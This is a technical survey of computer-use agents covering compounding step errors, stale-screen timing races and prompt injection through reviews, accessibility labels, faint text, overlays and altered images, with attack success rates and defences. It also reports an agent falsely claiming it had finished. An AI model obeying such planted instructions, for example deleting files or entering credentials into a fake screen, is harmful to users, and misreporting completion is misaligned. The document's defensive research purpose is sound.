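Small error rates matter because tasks have many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets 50 steps right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task in OSWorld 2.0 when it made one call at a time. Over 318 steps, the same formula gives about 4%.

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. A missed click often leaves the screen unchanged, so the agent can click again. If it repairs half of its errors, the chance of finishing 50 steps rises to 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. Errors also tend to cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose an agent makes no errors in half of its tasks and gets 98% of the steps right in the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but it finishes about 68% of its 50-step tasks,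 even without repairs.

Agents are more likely to repair some errors than others. Hu and colleagues looked for the root cause of each of 619 failed runs by six agents. They define the root cause as the earliest action that the agent didn't undo and without which the task was still solvable. Planning and perception accounted for 57.3% of root causes, deciding when to stop for 23.5%, and executing actions for 19.1%. The median error became evident 17 steps after it happened. In one run, a user asked for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a restaurant chain. Kimi-K3, the model running the agent, failed to open the order history at step 3 and carried on. The mistake became evident at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

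The researchers then restarted agents from their own faulty states, at various distances from the root cause, without warning them. The best result came from GPT-5.5, which completed 25.5% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when restarted 20 steps after the error. Recognizing the error helped only a little. Averaged over the six agents, runs succeeded 15.6% of the time when the agent recognized the error and 12.2% when it didn't.

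GPT-5.5 noticed more errors when it took control 25 steps after the error rather than 20 (21.0% against 16.2%), but it completed fewer tasks (18.9% against 25.5%). After 25 steps, the screenshot of the original mistake had dropped out of the agent's 20-image memory. Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences of an error become easier to see over time, while its cause becomes harder to trace.

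These recovery rates are lower than the rate for all errors would be, because the benchmark starts from failed runs and leaves out every error that an agent corrected. A single per-step error rate also gives the same weight to a missed click, which may add one step, and a misread quantity that has already gone into an order, which may make the whole task fail.

### Faults in structured state

An agent that reads an accessibility tree does not have to interpret pixels, but the information the application provides in the tree can be ambiguous or wrong even when no labels are missing.

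Names may not be unique. A page with three saved addresses may have three buttons called "Delete", and the name alone doesn't show which address each one removes. After the agent deletes one address, the program may rebuild the list, and the third "Delete" button may become the second. Wang and colleagues note that neither a label nor a position in the tree proves that an element is the same one as before. Their system ties each reference to a particular element and checks it immediately before acting. If the element has been replaced, the system refuses the action rather than looking for another element with a similar name.

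The metadata can be wrong or out of date. Liu and colleagues also found that some listed actions don't reliably change anything. A wrong entry can be harder to notice than a blurred image because it is a definite value, such as "not ticked". Any safeguard that reads the tree, such as the check for a $50 limit, will also use the wrong value.

Trees can also be too long to pass on in full. In a Zoom scheduling task that Liu and colleagues recorded, the opening screen had 52 candidate elements after filtering, and a later snapshot with the date picker open had 468 elements. Tool layers therefore shorten the list and may drop an element that the agent needs later, even though the application reported its state correctly.

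A successful call may have no effect. Under AT-SPI, the accessibility interface used on Linux desktops, a program can ask a button to perform its action. The reply confirms only that the program invoked the action, not that anything changed. Wang and colleagues distinguish input that was certainly never sent from input that may have been sent and whose effect is unknown. A simple error message would merge the two cases. The agent can safely repeat the action in the first case, but in the second, repeating "Place order" may buy everything twice. Feedback can also miss a change that did happen. In one task that Wang and colleagues recorded, the accessibility data didn't show a value the agent had entered, but a screenshot confirmed that it was there.

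An agent with more direct access to data doesn't necessarily understand what the data means any better. In an OSWorld 2.0 purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet file's XML, the text format in which the program stores its data, and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7, which stayed closer to the visible interface, left the workbook's layout intact but missed one approval.

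### Tracing a failure to its cause

An end-to-end visual agent uses one model to interpret the screenshot, decide what to do and choose the point to click. After a failed step, the basic log contains an image, a pair of coordinates and the next image. According to Liu and colleagues, this design merges the decisions about which element to use, what input to send and what evidence would confirm success. They list six possible causes of a failed step. The table applies these causes to the address form and adds a record that would help identify each one.

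| Cause | What might have happened | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Stale observation | A banner moved the button after the screenshot | The screen at the moment of the click |
| Ambiguous target selection | The model chose the "Save" button for the payment card | The element that the model intended |
| Coordinate conversion | The harness scaled the point incorrectly | The coordinates before and after scaling |
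| Focus mismatch | The Enter key went to a different field | The element that had keyboard focus |
| Application non-response | The button received the click and did nothing | The application's own event log |
| Weak verification | The site saved the address, but the agent saw no proof and tried again | The stored address |

Several of these look nearly the same in a screenshot log, which shows a click near a "Save" button and then a screen that looks unchanged. Even when the model clearly picked the wrong button, the reason may be unclear. It may have misread the heading above the payment form, which is a perception error, or read it correctly and misjudged which form the user meant, which is a reasoning error. If the model also writes an explanation such as "I will save the address", the log contains its stated intention but doesn't link the click coordinates to the element it intended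 to click.

A developer can narrow this down when the agent has to choose a listed element before acting. Liu and colleagues keep a trace of each step that shows whether the intended target was missing from the observation, filtered out, ranked too low, or operated with the wrong kind of input or without confirmation. The trace separates the choice of element from the click, but it doesn't show why the model chose one element over another. Some applications give no reliable feedback, so the agent can't tell whether its action worked.

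In long tasks, the cause of a failure may occur long before the failure becomes visible. Chen and colleagues add that it may predate the run, as when weak training data or overly broad permissions lead to an error that appears only in use. Hu and colleagues could locate root causes because their tasks include the correct value at every step and human annotators checked the test cases. A deployer whose agent works on other companies' software usually lacks these correct values and must trace the error back from the final result using whatever the harness recorded.

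## Latency: acting on a screen that has changed

An agent can read a screenshot correctly and still click the wrong thing, because the screen may change before the click arrives. Suppose an agent captures a checkout page and decides to click "Place order". While the model is working, a slow-loading banner pushes the page down, and the click lands on whatever now occupies that point. The observation-to-action gap, written Δ, is the time of the action minus the time of the observation:

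Δ = T_act − T_obs

Programmers call this kind of error a "time of check to time of use" race condition. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to file systems. A program checks that it may safely use a file and then opens the file by name. If someone makes the name point to a different file in between, the program opens the wrong one. For an agent, the check is the model's reading of the screen and the use is the click.

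Programmers can prevent the file error by using a handle to the open file instead of its name, or by combining the check and the use into one operation. An element reference is roughly like a file handle, while coordinates are more like a file name. Combining the two steps is harder, because browsers have no standard way to freeze a page while an outside program chooses its next action.

### How long the gap lasts

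*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the gap between capturing a screenshot and sending the resulting input, using times recorded by the agent's harness. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 on an Ubuntu virtual machine and attempted ten tasks from OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. With only ten tasks and a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds, the mean is uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 9 seconds.

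Newer models don't seem to have made the gap negligible. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) timed agents playing simple games and found average intervals of 2.9 to 11.1 seconds between actions, compared with 0.87 seconds for people. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort finishes an OSWorld task in about 90 seconds, using an average of 5.9 batches of actions. That is about 15 seconds per batch, including the time to carry out the actions and capture the next screenshot, so the gap itself is shorter.

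Batching several actions into one response saves time because the agent needs fewer screenshots and model calls. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra, at its highest tested effort, to one action per response, its score stayed at 91.6% but its mean task time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. However, the later actions in a batch rely on an older screenshot, so if clicking a field opens a dialog, the agent can type into the dialog without seeing it. A harness could allow batches for filling in forms but require a new screenshot before the agent clicks "Place order".

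### How often accidents would happen

The risk of an accident depends on the length of the gap and on how often the screen changes in a way that would spoil the action. Suppose such changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, regardless of what the agent is doing. The chance that at least one falls within a gap of length Δ is

P = 1 − e^(−λΔ)

With one relevant change every ten minutes, λ is 1/600 per second. A gap of 6.51 seconds then gives

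1 − e^(−6.51/600) ≈ 1.1% per action

Over 50 actions, the agent spends 50 × 6.51 = 325.5 seconds at risk, and the chance that a change spoils at least one action is

1 − e^(−325.5/600) ≈ 42%

With a gap of 0.1 seconds, the chance over 50 actions falls to about 0.8%.

The rate of one change per ten minutes is only an illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it. With the long gap, the risk over 50 actions is 1.1% at one relevant change per eight-hour day and over 99% at one per minute. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes most computer-use environments as naturally static while the agent reasons. This is fair for a spreadsheet or a settings panel, but less so for an inbox or a ticket shop. A deployer can estimate λ by recording the application for a few hours without the agent and counting the changes that would have moved or altered the controls the agent uses.

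The assumption that changes are independent of the agent is also doubtful, because many of them, such as menus opening and pages loading, are responses to its own clicks. Standard harnesses return a screenshot about two to three seconds after an action, which gives the application time to respond. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut this delay to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, GPT-6 Astra's mean task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Some screenshots arrived before the application had updated. In one case the agent opened a "Save As" dialog, received a screenshot without the dialog, and requested a new one 5.8 seconds later. Shortening every delay may therefore give the agent screenshots that don't yet show the result of its last action.

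### Slow actions and outdated actions

A faster model doesn't prevent every timing error. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four ways in which an agent can fail on a changing screen:

- Missed: the relevant information disappears before the agent observes it.
- Stale: newer information is available when the agent commits to an action, but the agent uses an older observation.
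- Invalidated: the action is right when the agent commits to it and wrong when the application receives it.
- Late: the action arrives after the opportunity has closed.

They tested agents on small applications that change while the model is working. In one, the agent has to click a drifting balloon. In another, a banner appears after two seconds and moves the button the agent is about to click. They compared three responses to the change: keeping the original action, running the model again on a new screenshot, and updating only the click position or typed text. The table shows successes out of 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model.

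| Change on the screen | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the position or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves the button | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

Running the model again works if the screen changes once and then stays still, but if the screen keeps changing, the new answer is also out of date. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, rerunning the model turned a click that would have hit it into a miss, because the second model call added too much delay. Updating the position took a median of about one millisecond.

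The updates are specific to each task, as Chen and Wang acknowledge, so a program has to know in advance which object to follow. The updates also don't change the agent's decision. If a trading signal reverses while the agent is thinking, the agent has to decide again. It would also have to reconsider a purchase if the "Place order" button moved because the page had added a delivery charge, since clicking the button's new position would carry out a decision the model made about the old total.

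Realtime-Bench illustrates how much pausing the screen can raise benchmark scores. Its 50 tasks include auctions, seat bookings and games. Claude Opus 5, at high reasoning effort, completed 70% of them when the environment was frozen during each model call, but only 14% when it kept running. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to 24%. The best of the twelve models reached 44% in live conditions. The agents received screenshots with the usable elements marked, so precise pointing was not the main obstacle.

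More reasoning sometimes lowered success on the live screen. At higher reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rose from 42% to 58% on the paused screen but fell from 16% to 8% on the live one. Tang and colleagues chose tasks in which delay affects success, so the size of these drops doesn't apply to ordinary office work. People don't always do better than agents under time pressure. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and human participants 7.3%, probably because people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules.

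### When someone times the change

The rate formula assumes that the timing of screen changes is independent of when the agent takes a screenshot. An attacker can violate this assumption by changing the screen shortly after a screenshot, which makes the change almost certain to fall in the gap before the agent acts, however rarely the screen changes by itself. Halving a six-second gap roughly halves the number of accidents, but it makes little difference to an attacker who needs only a fraction of a second.

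Xu calls the resulting error a "visual atomicity violation". An atomic operation is one that nothing can interrupt, and looking and clicking are not atomic. A click at point c is a violation if

c ∈ box(e*) at T_obs, and c ∈ box(e_A) at T_act, with e_A ≠ e*

Here box(e) is the rectangle that an element e occupies, e* is the element the agent meant to click, and e_A is an element the attacker controls. Under this definition, the chosen point belongs to one element when the agent looks and to another when it clicks. Without the condition about the attacker, the definition also describes the accident with the banner. Either way, it doesn't cover a price that rises while the "Place order" button stays where it is.

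Xu tested three kinds of attack: a window covering the whole screen, a window appearing over the intended button, and an invisible change inside a web page. Each percentage in the table comes from 45 trials without any defence.

| Kind of attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window over the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Window over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
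| Invisible change in the page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

The first row counts clicks that landed in the attacker's area, the second counts clicks that the attacker's window registered, and the third counts forms that reached the attacker's address. The second row's figures are low for GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus because Xu had placed the window where Claude tends to click, and the other two models clicked slightly lower. The low figures aren't evidence that either model noticed the attack. Xu expects that an attacker who adjusted for this difference would succeed nearly every time, but did not test it. Smaller overlays redirected no clicks in the trials with Claude. When a dialog covered the target, the agent usually reported that it couldn't continue, so the attack blocked the task without taking it over.

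These attacks don't need a prompt injection, since the model sees a genuine page and reasons correctly about it. Training a model to resist hostile instructions therefore doesn't help.

However, Xu makes the strong assumption that the attacker can already run code in the user's desktop session, for example through a malicious program or browser extension. Such code doesn't need administrator rights, but it could often read the user's files or send its own clicks without involving the agent. The results show how easily an agent's clicks can be redirected on a compromised computer, but not how often such attacks would occur. Deployers can remove much of the opportunity for them by running the agent on a separate machine with only trusted software.

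### Checking the screen again before the click

Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before each action and compares it with the one the model saw. Any one of its three layers can stop the action.

The first check compares a square of 160 × 160 pixels around the click point using structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images and falls as their structure diverges. It stops the action if the value is below 0.92. Ordinary activity gave values of at least 0.97 in Xu's calibration, while the window over the whole screen gave 0.632 and the window over the button gave 0.540.

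The second layer checks the rest of the screen and stops the action if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably in brightness. On a quiet desktop, a blinking cursor and the clock changed less than 0.05% of the pixels per second. The attack windows changed between 1.1% and 69%.

The third compares the lists of open windows and stops the action if a new window has a suspicious title. It can't detect the attack on the button, because the window involved is already on the list when the agent takes its screenshot.

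Together the layers stopped the window-based attacks in all 180 trials and added less than 0.1 seconds per action. The first layer caught 75 and the second caught 105, so the window list caught none that the others missed. Ninety of the trials used the smaller overlays, which had redirected no clicks even without a defence. Stopping the other 90 is still a good result, but Xu did not test an attacker who times an attack for the short interval between the second screenshot and the click.

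The check also has to let normal work continue. Xu saw no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. Even a rate of 1% per action would interrupt about 39% of 50-action tasks at least once. The second layer is particularly sensitive because its 0.2% threshold is only about 4,150 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 screen, the area of a square 64 pixels wide. A new-mail notification or an animated advertisement could exceed that. Xu recommends recalibrating the thresholds for each desktop environment, but looser thresholds would also let larger overlays through.

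The defence stopped only one of 45 trials with the invisible page change, and Xu attributes that one to unrelated browser animation. The two screenshots were identical, so comparing pixels could not have distinguished them. Xu suggests adding a DOM check but did not build one. A deployer who relies on this defence can claim some protection against visible changes on the desktop, but not against a page that looks the same and behaves differently.

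### Changes inside a web page

Jiang and colleagues studied the same race in browsers, with a weaker premise. Their attacker controls only a website that the agent visits and has no access to the user's computer. Many of the changes they tested also happen without an attacker. On the Forbes homepage, for instance, they saw an advertisement load late and cover part of the area where a reader would click to continue. They divide the changes into three types:

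- Interface changes add, move or cover elements, as a late advertisement does.
- Data changes alter a value while the page keeps its layout. A ticket might rise from $500 to $700 after the agent has decided to buy it under a $600 limit.
- Expiring state makes a step invalid after a time limit, as with a one-time login code.

The study tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases, nine on purpose-built pages and five on real sites such as eBay and Yahoo Finance. Seven agents failed all five cases with interface changes. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed them all because they act on elements through references. An action still reached its element if the page had moved it, and typically failed without hitting something else if the element had disappeared.

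Reading structured state was not enough by itself. The agent Midscene reads structured state but clicks at coordinates, and it failed in the same way as the screenshot-only agents. For this type of error, the action channel matters more than the observation channel.

All ten agents failed all nine cases with data changes or expiring state. A reference to the "Buy" button remains correct when the price next to it changes. These failures vary in seriousness. Two cases require a current stock or Bitcoin price and count an answer a few seconds old as a failure, though a person reading the price aloud could also give an outdated answer. An expired login code requires another attempt. Buying a $700 ticket when the user set a $600 limit costs money and breaks the user's instruction.

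The defence by Jiang and colleagues starts two monitors in the browser when the agent observes the page. One records changes to the DOM, including new elements, altered text and disabled buttons. The other records changes in the size of visible elements. Just before the action, the harness reads both records and proceeds only if they are empty. Otherwise, it stops and alerts the user. A hybrid system by Wang and colleagues checks only the element about to receive input.

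Jiang and colleagues added the monitors to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the monitors, every case went wrong at least once. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's prompt made no measurable difference. With the monitors, no case went wrong, and the delay was under 0.05 seconds per cycle.

About 0.13 seconds remain between the last check and the action. An attacker has to hit this window without knowing exactly when the model will finish. If planning time is equally likely to take any value between a and b seconds, and the remaining window lasts w seconds, the attacker's best chance per attempt is

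w / (b − a)

provided that w is shorter than b − a. With planning times from 10 to 15 seconds, this gives 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In 1,000 real trials of each of two timing strategies, the attack succeeded two and three times, or 0.2% and 0.3%. Fifty independent attempts at 0.3% would still succeed at least once about 14% of the time. But a change that comes too early triggers the alert, so a deployer who ends the task at the first alert leaves the attacker far fewer attempts.

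The monitors detect that the page has changed but not whether the change matters. An advertisement that refreshes every 30 seconds, for example, would change during about 22% of gaps of 6.51 seconds. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates can cause unnecessary pauses, but they give no false-alarm rate for normal browsing. The monitors cover embedded pages only if they come from the same site, which can exclude a card-payment form. They also can't detect a desktop window that covers the browser, so they protect against different changes than Xu's check does. Neither study tested the monitors on Xu's invisible page change.

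Closing the remaining gap between the check and the click would require browser support. Jiang and colleagues propose letting an agent attach a condition to an action. The browser would then click only if the target still had the expected properties, making the check and the click a single operation. This check would still miss a price that the shop has changed on its server but not yet sent to the page.

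### Reading a tree can widen the gap

References protect an agent from some changes on the screen, but the harness needs time to collect the structured state behind them, and this can be slow on a desktop. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) measured the delay for Agent S2, a framework running on GPT-4.1, using one task from each of nine applications. The paper first reported its measurements in June 2025, with models that are now old. Building the accessibility tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, and the LibreOffice office programs were among the slowest because their windows contain many elements. If a harness takes the screenshot before it builds the tree, the screenshot ages by that amount before the model starts.

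The tree also added thousands of tokens to each model call and often made the agent use more of its 50 allowed steps.

| Application | Steps with screenshots | Steps with screenshots and tree |
|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Writer | 21 | 50 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 32 | 50 |
| LibreOffice Calc | 14 | 50 |
| Thunderbird | 14 | 20 |
| VS Code | 9 | 13 |
| VLC | 3 | 3 |
| Chrome | 11 | 8 |
| Operating system | 8 | 5 |
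| GIMP | 49 | 17 |

Each application had only one task, so an unlucky run could account for any single row. Adding numbered marks to the screenshot, along with the tree, brought Writer down to 16 steps and Calc to 10, which suggests that how the agent receives the structure matters. The experiment never tested the tree without screenshots, so it doesn't show that an agent using only the tree would be slower.

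For agents that use only screenshots, the model accounts for most of the delay. In the same study, planning and reflection took about 87% of Agent S2's time on average, while capturing screenshots took less than 2%. *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to make agents faster, reports that the raw DOM of a web page can reach 800,000 tokens, although one method of selecting relevant lines cuts accessibility trees by more than half on average. It also reports that methods that zoom in on parts of a screenshot need extra processing, and that one of them lengthened the average run by about 67%. The additional model calls also make the original screenshot older by the time the agent clicks.

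## Mixed-trust content: who wrote what the agent reads

A checkout page usually combines text from several sources. The shop wrote the menu and the "Place order" button, an advertiser supplied the banner, and a stranger wrote the product review. The operating system may draw a warning over the page. An agent has to treat these sources differently, because an instruction in a review has no authority over the user's order. It therefore needs provenance, a record of where each piece of content came from.

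A browser has part of this record before it draws the page. For example, it stores the fact that the banner came from a different server than the menu. But a screenshot copies only the colour values of the drawn pixels, so it contains no record of the sources. If a customer uploads a photo that exactly copies the shop's error message, the screen can look the same as when the shop reports a real error. This is ambiguity in the strict sense, Ω(s₁) = Ω(s₂).

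Most imitations are less exact, and layout and style give clues to the source. But the writer can often imitate those too, and an agent can misjudge them. Guohong Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a user asked a phone agent to delete some recipes. The agent read a third party's text on the screen, took it as a sign that the recipe app was faulty, and opened the phone's settings to clear the app's data.

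In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source Android agents with a malicious app that covered the messaging app WeChat with a copy of its login screen. In all 100 trials, the agent typed the user's credentials into the copy. A person might have been fooled too. The screenshot doesn't show which app is in the foreground, but an agent can get this information from Android. The fixes listed in The Hacker News's account of the study include checking the foreground app before and after each action.

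### What structured state keeps

Structured state preserves some information about where content came from that is lost in rendering. The DOM keeps an advertisement in its own frame, with the address of the site that supplied it. But the review and the menu usually come from the same server in the same document, and both appear in the DOM as ordinary text. The page may not include the shop's database record of who wrote the review. Frame boundaries therefore offer more protection against a hostile advertiser than against a customer who writes a hostile review.

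Many attackers need no more access than a customer has. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) restricts its attackers to places where a site normally lets people write, such as forum comments, chat messages and shared files. On phones, according to *MobileProbe* (2026), an attacker needs a special privilege to draw a window over other apps, but not to show a notification, malicious text or a fake dialog inside an app.

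Agents that read only the accessibility tree also misjudge who wrote the text. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, placed instructions in user-editable fields on copies of six popular sites. On the copy of DoorDash, a food-delivery service, they replaced reviews with text posing as an administrative policy. Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose task was to collect negative reviews, took the text for the site's own terms and clicked the planted button. On a related task, it found a friendlier version of the text suspicious and warned the user. The tree delivered the wording correctly both times, but the model's judgement of who wrote it depended on the tone.

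Page and application authors also write the labels in the tree. The hidden label on the invented "Place order" button holds the price, but its author could put an instruction there instead. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of injection detectors, uses that kind of label in four of its five templates for attacks through structured state.

*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested such hidden text on Android phones. The test app showed harmless text on the screen and exposed an additional instruction only in the accessibility tree. The instruction was to open the phone's settings, find the build number and report it. In the MobileRun agent framework, the attack succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with the model Gemma 4 31B and 13 of 20 with Qwen3.6 35B.

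In half of those trials, the agent also received a screenshot without the instruction in it, which was evidence that the user couldn't see the text. The attack succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with the screenshot and 16 of 20 without it. Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest that the harness could compare the tree with the screenshot itself. But the trees of ordinary pages also contain off-screen content and image descriptions, so a rule that flagged every mismatch would stop the agent on many of those pages.

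### What people see and what agents read

Each channel can contain material that a person looking at the display would miss.

| Content | Person looking at the display | Screenshot | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in an ordinary review | Visible | Visible | Listed |
| Words inside a picture | Visible | Visible | Only with a text alternative |
| Very faint text on a web page | Usually unnoticed | Present | Listed |
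| Text under a phone's rounded corner | Hidden by the casing | Present | Depends on how the app draws it |
| Instruction in an accessibility label | Hidden | Absent | Listed |
| Slight changes to a picture's pixels | Usually unnoticed | Present | Absent |

The row on accessibility labels assumes a sighted user. Someone using a screen reader might hear the planted label and miss the text in the picture.

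Zhang and colleagues tested how well six vision models read faint text on a phone's screen. They overlaid a harmless phrase at opacities from 2% to 20% and asked each model to extract it, with 20 trials at each level. At 2%, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it every time, Qwen3-VL-Plus 19 times and AutoGLM-Phone 18 times. Results improved little at higher opacities because they were already close to perfect.

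The arithmetic explains why software can recover such text. Black text at 2% opacity on a white background gives pixels with a brightness of

0.98 × 255 ≈ 250

compared with 255 for the background. A difference of five levels out of 255 is hard for people to notice, but the image file stores it exactly. The study cites earlier research for its claim that people usually miss text below about 5% opacity. Whether a particular user would notice it also depends on the screen and the lighting.

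The result shows that the model can read faint text, but the phrase contained no command, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would obey an attacker's instructions. Twenty trials also leave some uncertainty, since a score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 68% and 99%, and even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a rate as low as 83%.

The attack also works only if the user has installed a malicious app with permission to draw over other windows and has enabled a debugging connection to a computer. The study did not cover iPhones or the assistants that phone makers preinstall. Zidong Zhang, its first author, told The Hacker News that the team had no evidence of anyone using the techniques outside a controlled setting.

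In two related tests, the model's input differed even more from the visible display. All five agents read text under the phone's rounded corners, where the casing covers pixels that still appear in a screenshot. In the other test, the malicious app altered the screenshot file before it reached the model, which worked in at least 19 of 20 trials against four of the five agents. A person supervising the phone would have seen a normal screen throughout both tests.

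This weakens any safeguard that relies on a person watching the agent. It also means the log has to contain the exact input the model received. If the harness sends the model both a screenshot and a tree but logs only the screenshot, an investigator can't find an instruction that arrived through the tree.

### Pictures that mislead without words

An attacker can also alter a picture's pixels so that it looks normal to a person but changes the model's output. This works only on agents that receive images. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested altered pictures on shopping agents that had clear price limits. The attacks succeeded about 80% of the time when the researchers had full access to the model. In a simplified test where the agent made a single choice of where to click, pictures made without such access worked about 35–41% of the time on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.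 Verifying the choice before acting, together with a more robust image encoder, cut the success rate against screenshot agents to below 10% but reduced accuracy somewhat on normal pages.

These attacks don't transfer freely. *AgentHijack* (2026) studies small image patches that make desktop agents run commands, and concludes that a patch must match both the target model and the way the harness interprets its output. An attacker who knows neither is better off using text, which every capable model can read. The closed models in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* are also several generations old.

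### Does a second channel reduce attacks?

Liao and colleagues tested whether adding an accessibility tree to screenshots makes agents harder to hijack. Their agents worked on an Ubuntu desktop connected to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. A planted message told the agent to do something harmful on the computer, such as deleting a system file, and claimed that the user's task required it. They counted an attack as successful if a program confirmed the harm after at least one of three runs. They counted it as attempted if a judge model found that the agent pursued the attacker's goal, whether or not it finished.

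| Agent | Succeeded, screenshot | Succeeded, with tree | Attempted, screenshot | Attempted, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 54.2% | 92.5% | 79.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3% | 33.5% | 59.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2% | 16.4% | 74.4% | 58.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9% | 38.7% | 64.4% | 53.8% |
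| Operator without its checks | 30.9% | 20.7% | 47.8% | 33.8% |
| Operator | 7.6% | 8.5% | 14.1% | 11.7% |

Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent at the time, is the only agent whose attack success rate rose, and chance could easily explain the rise. Attempts fell for all seven agents. All these models are now old, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

The size of the tree's apparent benefit is also uncertain because the tree condition probably used only one version of each attack scenario. The benchmark has 216 scenarios in four versions each, or 864 tests. The study's unrounded percentages fit about 834 tests per agent with screenshots alone but only about 215 with the tree. The versions differ in how detailed the user's instructions are, and this alone changed the results. With screenshots, attacks on the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet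 succeeded 47.5% of the time when the instructions were vague and 38.5% when they were detailed, close to its 38.7% with the tree. If the tree tests used detailed instructions, part of the apparent benefit came from the instructions.

Liao and colleagues suggest that the text in the tree helps a model recognize an injection, but their own test of detectors gives this explanation little support. They asked three models to look for injections in 50 of the most dangerous cases, once using the tree and once using the screenshot. Only GPT-4.1 did better with the tree, finding 28% compared with 2% with the screenshot. GPT-4o found 8% with the tree and 30% with the screenshot, and o4-mini found 10% with each.

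Adding the tree also lowered success on the user's own task for all six agents compared, from 96.2% to 84.4% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent that completes fewer tasks may also complete fewer attacks. But the study limited these runs to ten steps, and newer models may not show the same drop. *ProjGuard* (2026) reports that adding a tree left GPT-5.2's task completion at 59.0% and raised Claude Opus 4.5's from 61.5% to 68.0%.

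Korgul and colleagues instead started with a tree and added screenshots, testing Gemini 2.5 Flash on a copy of Google Calendar. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs (8.7%) with the tree alone and 11 of 105 (10.5%) with both, a difference that is not statistically significant.

One study found that screenshots plus a tree did better than screenshots alone, and the other found that the same combination did about as well as a tree alone. Both results would hold if the tree supplied most of the useful information and the screenshot added little. Together they don't show that trees are safer than screenshots, because neither study compared the two directly, and the studies used different models, tasks and attacks.

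The calendar test is also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points lower with screenshots to 10 points higher. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 8% would require about 3,200 runs per condition. The agent completed only about a tenth of the ordinary calendar tasks, so in some runs it may never have reached the planted text.

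Deivasigamani and colleagues ran a comparison on 2026 models, also adding screenshots to a tree, in two configurations of MobileRun. In the direct configuration, one model chooses the actions. In the other, a planning model instructs a second model, which carries out the actions. The figures below exclude an attack on the planner's stored guidance, which reaches the agent without passing through the screen or the tree. Each percentage is based on eight attacks, with five trials per attack.

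| Model and configuration | Tree only | Tree and screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, direct | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with planner | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3.6 35B, direct | 55.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.6 35B, with planner | 52.5% | 45.0% |

Only the 30-point fall for Gemma with a planner is too large to attribute easily to chance, and even that assumes the trials were independent. Much of the fall comes from the attack that drew a message over the browser, whose successes dropped from five of five trials to none. In four of the five failed trials, the agent still adopted the injected instruction in its reasoning but took no unauthorized action. The attacks through a web page and a shopping list succeeded every time in that configuration, with or without screenshots.

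The comparisons don't show that adding a channel generally makes an agent safer. A second channel can supply a missing fact, but it can also deliver another copy of the attacker's text.

### What else moves the attack rate

The type of content seems to matter more than the channel. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of injections through user-generated content in phone apps, found that results varied more with the attacker's aim and the app than with the model. Attack success rates were at least 30% in apps built around cards of user content, such as Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu, and lower in chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. On the desktop, however, Liao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often through the chat service. In their tests the user had told the agent to ask a colleague for technical help, so a message containing commands looked like the expected answer.

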